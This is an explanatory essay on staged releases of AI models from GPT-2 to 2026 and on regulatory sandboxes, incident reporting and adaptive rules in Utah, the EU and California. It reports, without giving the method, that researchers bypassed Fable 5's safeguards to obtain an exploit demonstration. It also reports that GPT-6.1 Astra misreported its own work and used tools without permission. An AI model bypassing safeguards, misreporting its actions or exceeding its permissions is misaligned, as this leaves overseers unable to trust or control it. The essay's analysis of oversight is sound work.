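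## Staged releases of AI models, from GPT-2 to 2026

Several of the economic models favour starting with a limited group of users and widening access as evidence comes in. AI developers have released some models in roughly this way since 2019, for two purposes. One is to learn about the model. The release is then an experiment if somebody measures the results and those results can change what happens next. The other is to give the people who maintain important software time to fix its flaws before attackers get a similar model. This head start can make the later public release safer even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

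### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had built four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and mass-produce abuse on social media, so it published the smallest version that month, the next in May, the third in August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners studied during those nine months.

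Once OpenAI released a version of GPT-2, anyone could download it and OpenAI could not take it back. So each stage gave the public a more capable model, whereas most later staged releases gave more people access to the same model.

Four research institutions signed up to study GPT-2 between release stages. Cornell researchers had GPT-2 continue the opening of a New York Times article and asked people to judge the resulting stories. Readers found the best stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to the rate for real articles. In a follow-up, credibility differed less between the third version and the largest than between the second and the third. This suggests that withholding the largest version protected people less once the third was public.

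Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models could produce text consistent with each ideology. The extra training also made the text harder for an existing detector to recognise. Researchers at the universities of Oregon and Texas studied bias and the statistical traces GPT-2 leaves in its text.

OpenAI built its own detector, which identified text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy when half the samples were written by people. It would be much less useful on the wider internet. If 1 in 100 articles came from GPT-2, and the detector misclassified human and GPT-2 articles equally often, only about 1 in 6 of the articles it flagged would be machine-written.

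This work needed only outside researchers with access to a model that the public did not have, so it counts as testing before release. The evidence from use came mainly from watching online forums, where OpenAI found some people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February. These people showed little technical skill, and OpenAI found no sign that they were building anything. OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and published the largest version.

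That finding was weaker than it sounds. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Until November, it could also only observe misuse of the smaller versions. Getting convincing messages out of GPT-2 was still difficult without a person checking them, so propagandists had little reason to use it. The forum discussions did contain one useful hint, since people talked about spam, which later turned up among the real misuses of GPT-3.

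Experts disagreed about whether to withhold GPT-2. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced GROVER, a similar model that wrote fake news, reported that it was good at detecting its own output, and argued that publishing such models would help defenders. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this finding, because a detector based on a model that does not generate text did better than one based on GPT-2. OpenAI also pointed out that publishing a model to help defenders gives it to attackers too.

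Outsiders can also cut a delay short. During the nine months, a student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 and decided not to publish the copy, but a group at Brown University published its own copy, partly to show that it could be done. Leaks can also end a delay early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own computers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

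### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic spent several weeks using Claude Mythos Preview to search for security flaws before announcing the model on 7 April 2026. The model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

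Project Glasswing gave the model to the organisations that could fix such flaws, with up to $100 million of free use. Its main purpose was to give them a head start, because Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed, as far as it could disclose them.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model on the first day, and had never before published one for a model it was not selling. It also described some flaws that software makers had already repaired. For others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can recompute the code to check that the company has not changed its account.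 This is a good way to keep a dangerous finding secret for a while without asking outsiders to take it on trust.

Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a consequential breakthrough and a departure from how companies had released their leading models. The part of Anthropic's plan most like an experiment was separate from Glasswing. The company wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and improve them before releasing anything like Mythos to the public.

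### Fable 5, released and withdrawn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos announcement. It was the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. A day after the launch, Anthropic dropped a hidden limit on using Fable 5 for AI research, as Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic had set the limit itself, so the limit was not a risk that only use could reveal.

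The safeguards were a better test of what people can learn from a public release. Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and issued the export order that led Anthropic to shut down both models on 12 June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models the company tested could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By this account, the method gave attackers nothing they did not already have. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the order on 30 June,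 and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

The Glasswing partners could not have found this weakness in their nine weeks, because the model they were using did not have Fable 5's safeguards. A few skilled researchers found it, and they could have done so before the launch if Anthropic had given them the public version and asked them to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic has since promised the government early access to both its most advanced models and their safeguards, and has invited security researchers to submit ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

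Governments and companies also had no agreed way to judge such a finding. The government responded to the report with export controls, while Anthropic considered the problem minor. Anthropic and several partners are now drafting a scale that rates a method by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If governments and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they might have settled the matter without withdrawing the model.

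### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon

The request to limit GPT-5.6 came out of talks between OpenAI and two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Stan reported that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* adds that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities.

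The government mainly wanted to limit misuse of the model. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, and a few businesses could answer that within days.

On 30 September, Google gave cybersecurity defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that outside Google, only members of its Fairwind Program could use the model. More than 650 organisations had joined since the programme opened at the start of that month. They received a version without the safeguards against cyberattacks, while Google continued to strengthen those safeguards for everyone else. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

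Google had given no date for a general launch. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that the company planned to admit paying software developers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan next. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, covers the Fairwind Program, tests by outside organisations and attempts to get round the safeguards.

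Both models reached the public after 13 days. That is long enough to learn whether a safeguard frustrates programmers, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Beaumont reported a delay, but Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped this version altogether and would work on making its successors safer. No customer got access to the model.

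The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less consistently honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to act without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found both faults in its own tests, which is evidence against the view that developers can discover such behaviour only by releasing a model.

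Use inside the company may have helped improve those tests. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitored internal trial of another long-running model in July revealed behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed, and that the company stopped the trial and added new tests before restoring limited access. The trial was a small staged release, and it worked as an experiment by exposing a gap in the tests.

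Academic experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the September decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would want a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford was also pleased but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place, so developers need evidence that an improvement holds in other situations.

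Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical of slowing down, arguing that companies talk about it while little changes, and that people need clear regulation led by governments. This is an objection to leaving the decision to companies, and it is compatible with holding back a model that has failed its tests.

Baronchelli pointed out that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each agent alone, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. Wide release could reveal these effects, but researchers can also study them by running large groups of agents in an isolated environment. Baronchelli wants developers to slow deployment while that research continues.

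### Hand-picked users and private findings

The table compares the four limited releases. GPT-6.1 Astra is missing because it had no outside users.

| Model | First outside users | Time to public release | What those users could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Research partners | Nine months | How strangers would misuse it |
| Mythos Preview | More than 50 organisations | 63 days, to the related Fable 5 | Whether Fable 5's safeguards would hold |
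| GPT-5.6 | Customers the government had cleared | 13 days | How attackers would approach it |
| Gemini 4 Argon | More than 650 organisations | 13 days | Whether the public version's safeguards would hold |

Who gets access to a preview matters more than how many people do. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 would try to use a model for an attack, and 1 in 100 of those would get past its safeguards. Among 100 million users, there would be 10,000 attempts and 100 successes. Among vetted security professionals, there might be no attempts, and extending the preview for a year would not change that. Customers who know the government has their names will probably also be more careful than anonymous ones.

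Releasing a model to a small group can also miss uncommon failures. If all 650 Fairwind organisations had used Argon and none had suffered a particular failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 organisation in 220, by the rule of three. For a group of 50, like Glasswing's, it could be as high as about 1 in 17.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. The board could include people the developer would not think of, and it would reassure auditors who fear losing access if they report something unflattering. Amazon's researchers evidently did report a problem with a model from Amazon's partner Anthropic, but Amazon can risk straining that relationship. A small research group that depends on early access may be more reluctant to report problems.

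Findings can also stay private. Glasswing's partners agreed to share information only as far as they were able, which is reasonable while attackers could still exploit a flaw. Secrecy about a model's general behaviour is harder to justify. Baronchelli noted that outsiders could not tell from the information OpenAI had released how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. They therefore could not judge whether the company had been too cautious or had set its standard too low for earlier models.

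Each company also decides for itself what is safe enough. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an earlier Astra model, and it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough to carry on. Anthropic's models may have been better protected, or Anthropic may have used a more lenient standard. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, which gave them reasons to avoid both scandal and delay.

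### What wide release would have risked

These limits are a reason to design staged releases better, but they do not show that an immediate public release would have been wiser. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have started looking for the same flaws on the same day, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't been fixed. People would have learned quickly how criminals use such a model, but they would have learned it from cyberattacks on hospitals and banks, and some of the harm, such as the exposure of medical records, could not be undone.

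The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious software flaws and partners with early access repair ten a day. After 13 days, 870 would remain for attackers to find, and after 63 days, 370. A longer head start therefore helps even if nobody learns anything about the model. The benefit also depends on users installing the repairs, and it shrinks once a rival publishes an equally capable model.

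Releasing the full GPT-2 model immediately would probably have done little harm. The delay also did little harm, because people could already build writing aids and programming tools with the smaller versions. OpenAI could not have been sure in February 2019 that an immediate release would do little harm, and nine months was a short time to wait to find out, though it learned more about how GPT-2 writes than about how people would misuse it.

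Public use would have been a poor way to learn about GPT-6.1 Astra's mistakes. A user can report a problem when a model deletes the wrong file and admits it, but if the model claims to have left the file alone, the user may not notice for months, and the company's records will wrongly count that user as satisfied. A wide release would have exposed many more people to this model's mistakes while making a good share of them harder to find.

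## Sandboxes, conditional approval and rules that review themselves

A company that releases an AI system in stages picks the users, keeps the findings and decides what they mean. Governments can take over some of these choices. They already do this when they approve a drug early and require a trial later, and they would do it under the adjustable speed caps that economists propose. Judging such a rule requires knowing what evidence must be produced, who sees it, and what decision follows.

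### Prescription renewals in Utah

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes existing rules for one company for a limited time. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, and that it recommends changes to the law based on what it learns.

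Its best-known trial involves Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle. The AI checks it against a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs, but no controlled substances.

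The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic sends the Office a monthly report with the number of requests accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, any complaints, and a random sample of cases. It must also report any bad health outcome it becomes aware of, which is a weaker duty than checking on every patient.

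The contract names the measures for each phase but gives no passing thresholds. It doesn't say, for instance, how often doctors must agree with the AI before the second phase can begin. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that the system must show consistent safety first. The Office can also end the trial at any time and for any reason. That power lets the Office respond to surprises, but neither the company nor its critics can tell in advance what would count as failure.

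About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents, though outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses. The Office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had put safety data first and left most other measurements for later phases.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% is generous because a second doctor was consulted only after an unfavourable first opinion, which could only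 raise the approval rate. A fairer check would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought 31% of those escalations, or about 9% of all requests, were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. Real use taught the company something useful, but the earlier results would be weaker evidence about the retuned system. A careful regulator would restart the count of 250 after any large change.

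Even without changes, 250 patients are few for 190 drugs that range from vitamin D to blood thinners. If 1% of patients take a particular blood thinner, the first phase would include two or three patients who take it, and a clean overall record would provide almost no evidence about how the AI handles that drug.

The trial has also moved slowly. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner still had to authorise every request in early November 2026, ten months after the state announced the trial. So there is no evidence yet on how the AI performs when no doctor checks its decisions first.

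In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewals are not low-risk paperwork, because a patient's condition may have changed or a lab test may be overdue. That is a good reason to start with a phase of full review, but not to end the trial, because full review is how the state can find out whether the AI detects such problems.

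The state refused to suspend the trial but offered to review the data with the board, and the two later set up a joint working group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examined whether the trial should require access to a patient's existing health record.

### Acne prescriptions and the first 500 patients

Nolla Health's trial, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI writes new prescriptions. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

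Suppose none of these patients has a serious reaction. The table uses the rule of three to show how high the true rate could still be. It also shows the chance that a harm affecting 1 patient in 1,000 would have appeared at least once.

| Patients with no serious event | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

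The first 100 patients are enough to expose a very bad system. If it seriously harmed 1 patient in 20, there would be a 99% chance of seeing at least one case. But even if none of 500 patients were seriously harmed, that would still be compatible with a rate of 6 per 1,000, which would be alarming for an acne cream.

The limit of 0.6% is also slightly too favourable. During the first 100 prescriptions, a physician can stop a dangerous one before the patient gets it, so the absence of harm reflects both the AI's decisions and the physician's checks. The AI acts before a physician reviews the prescription only for the next 400 patients, and the upper limit based on those patients alone is 0.75%.

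Physicians' corrections are more informative than injuries at this stage. Wrong prescriptions are much more common than serious reactions to them, so reviewers can measure the error rate with far fewer patients. If they found nothing to correct in 100 prescriptions, the AI's rate of unacceptable choices would probably be below 3%. If they corrected ten, the state would have good reason to delay the next stage even if nobody had been hurt.

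The last stage is the weakest. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and makes one dangerous mistake, while a physician checks a tenth of the cases. Each week the sample has a 10% chance of including the mistake. The physician would need more than six months to have a 95% chance of catching even one, and by then the AI would have made nearly 30. Patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner, but someone wrongly treated for acne may go to another doctor instead of complaining.

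The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from the day customers can use the service. It bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service and gives auditors vetted by the Office access to its data. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that Nolla's was one of three new medical trials that could eventually provide care without human review. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that all three trials come with outside evaluators. That is an improvement, because Doctronic's own doctors assessed its first results.

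### A draft law before the results

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on medical AI that the Office published on 24 November 2026 for the legislature's 2027 session. Under the draft, a system would need a sandbox agreement to act before a clinician had meaningfully reviewed its decision. Checking only a sample of decisions, or checking a decision after the treatment has reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review. The later phases of both trials would therefore stay inside the sandbox.

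The draft also responds to a complaint about the renewal trial. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, had written that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injured patients. The draft would let patients sue whoever controls such a system for malpractice, as they could sue a doctor, and would bar sandbox agreements from waiving that liability.

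The sandbox was meant to do this, since its findings are supposed to help lawmakers write better rules. But when the draft appeared, Nolla's trial was seven weeks old, and Doctronic's was still in its first phase according to the latest report, from earlier that month. Utah may have learned a good deal about contracts, complaints and doctors' concerns, but it cannot have learned much from these two trials about the safety of AI that treats patients unsupervised, which the draft would allow only in the sandbox.

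From 28 December, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Another part of Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain this information before they use a tool, which could produce evidence beyond the sandbox. The sepsis model's weakness went unnoticed for three years partly because hospitals had not made such checks.

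### Europe's postponed machinery

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for sandboxes, for tests on real users outside them, and for reports of serious incidents. Most of its strict requirements concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams. The requirements for listed uses like these were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. It has also postponed the requirements for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

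| Tool | Evidence and who sees it | Decision it can lead to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National sandbox | An exit report for the national authority, open to the European Commission | Easier proof of compliance, or suspension of the trial | Each country has until August 2027, a year later than planned |
| Test on real users | A plan, any serious incidents and final results, for the national authority | Approval, suspension or an early end | Available since August 2026, but developers have little need of it yet |
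| Incident report on a high-risk system | Deaths, serious injuries and similar harm, for the national authority | Measures within seven days, up to a recall | Of little effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| Incident report on the most powerful general models | Serious incidents and possible remedies, for the EU's AI Office | Corrections, restrictions or a recall | A duty since August 2025, which the AI Office can enforce since August 2026 |

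A company that follows its agreed sandbox plan in good faith cannot be fined under the act, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. The public sees the exit report only if the company and the authority agree. Spain started early, and in 2025 it chose 12 systems for its sandbox and used the experience to write guides to the act. The guides help companies comply and show officials where the rules are unclear, but they provide little information about whether the systems harm anyone.

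A test on real users can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Requiring reversibility protects people, but it also makes the tests best suited to studying harms that people can undo. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test plan normally counts as approved. American drug law had a similar default until Congress removed it after thalidomide.

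The postponement weakens both tools. Until December 2027, a company can sell a system that sorts job applicants without meeting the high-risk requirements, so it gains little by asking for a supervised trial first. Delaying this restriction also removes a reason for companies to produce evidence.

For high-risk systems, a company must report most serious incidents within 15 days, a death within 10, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The duty to report begins once the company has established that its system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have caused it. This works when a machine injures a worker, but it would miss a small rise in depression among a chatbot's users, even if the chatbot counted as high-risk.

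The EU changed this timetable before the high-risk rules had produced any evidence about how well they worked. The Commission said it did so because technical standards and other support were not ready. Writing in The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mention that commentators also saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the revision. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also want regulators to study how well they are learning from the evidence they collect.

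The act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses every year and the whole act every few years. The Commission can add or remove high-risk uses without a new law. Whether it learns anything from these reviews will depend on the incident reports and exit reports that national authorities send, most of which do not exist yet.

### California's confidential reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, where outsiders would otherwise see very little.

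The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or from a loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An intrusion into another company's computers that injured nobody might not qualify, although developers have learned a lot from incidents of this size.

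Aviation has a better source of warnings from minor incidents. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, controllers and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration offers limited protection from penalties to those who report. California's law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require companies to count near misses.

SB 53's first reports have yielded no official public evidence yet. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary before 1 January 2027. A report also triggers no decision about the model. The office cannot order a company to withdraw the model, and the attorney general can seek penalties only for breaches of the law's own requirements, such as failing to report. The summary goes to the legislature and the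 governor, who may or may not act on it.

SB 53 does provide for its own revision in one respect. Each year from 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This is sensible because the law relies on a threshold of computing power, and more efficient training methods could produce dangerous models below it.

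### Advice to monitor before restricting

A 2024 federal plan put gathering evidence before restriction. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting published model weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, so it recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

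The plan soon lost its political backing. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report, and that July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish model weights. The government still did some monitoring, including tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported in September 2025 that agents built on the most secure of these models were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

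But the government had not said what result would lead it to restrict a model, so the test had no set consequence. NTIA's approach also depends on acting before a dangerous model's weights are public, because monitoring cannot undo their release.

### Whether regulators learn

Finance has the longest experience with sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 regulators have adopted the idea since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced it in 2015. But most research on the results measures how the companies fared.

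*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that British firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any rose by about half. Investors evidently took admission as a good sign. The increase in funding doesn't show that officials discovered a risk they would otherwise have missed, or wrote a better rule because of it.

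In its 2017 review, the British regulator reported that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group went on towards a wider launch. This would be a good result if officials had admitted only promising products, but it could equally mean that the tests were too lenient to stop bad products. To find out which, researchers would need to follow the products for years and compare complaints and losses with those from similar products that skipped the sandbox.

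Rules with built-in plans for revision seem to be rare outside finance too. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American environmental, health and safety programmes that both produced new knowledge and revised their rules in response. They found only a few. This was a first survey, not a complete count, but they were looking for successes, so the small number is stronger evidence that such programmes are rare.

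The limits on fine particles in the air are one of the better examples. American law requires the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years with advice from independent scientists. When the agency set its first limits for fine particles in 1997, industry disputed the studies that linked them to deaths. Congress paid for more research, and the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly, reanalysed the original data. In 2000 it confirmed the main findings. The EPA finished its next review in 2006, four years late, and tightened the daily limit.

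This arrangement had a review date, research funding, and a referee both sides could accept. Utah's trials have a review date and now have outside evaluators. SB 53 has a yearly review of its definitions but no research programme. The particle limits stayed in force while scientists checked them, so people could learn whether the restriction was justified without lifting it.

### Capture, endings and staff

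A regulator that works closely with a company may come to share its interests. Utah's Office has to both protect the public and foster innovation, and those aims can conflict. The state says it does not promote any company, yet the Utah Department of Commerce titled its announcement *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. But the state also disclosed that outside testers had found weaknesses, which an office favoring the company might have kept quiet. Setting pass marks in advance would guard against favoritism better than relying on good intentions, because officials would find it harder to explain away a poor result.

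Critics can fairly fault small trials, but the remedy is usually a better design rather than an immediate full release. States that test similar systems could use the same definitions and pool their results. Utah could also measure benefits properly by offering renewals to a random half of eligible volunteers first and comparing how many in each half kept taking their medicine. The last phase of Doctronic's contract instead adds measures of customer satisfaction and renewal time, neither of which shows whether patients are healthier.

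Doctronic's contract allows 12 months and one extension of up to 12 more. Utah's draft would let systems act without prior review only under such temporary agreements, so unless lawmakers add another route to permission, even a system that passed every test would lose its permission when the last agreement expired. Lawmakers could also keep extending the agreements, which would make approval permanent in practice without anyone formally granting it. They can avoid both outcomes by specifying in the law beforehand which results lead to ordinary approval and which to withdrawal.

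The hardest problem may be the shortage of people to read the evidence, because a regulator learns nothing from extra reports without staff who can interpret them. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. California assigned incident reports to an emergency agency, which is used to handling disasters but not to judging whether a model deceived its developer. Doctronic's monthly reports include excerpts from randomly chosen cases, and somebody with medical training has to read them closely enough to notice a pattern. A government can charge companies for this work, as the FDA has charged drug makers for reviews since 1992.
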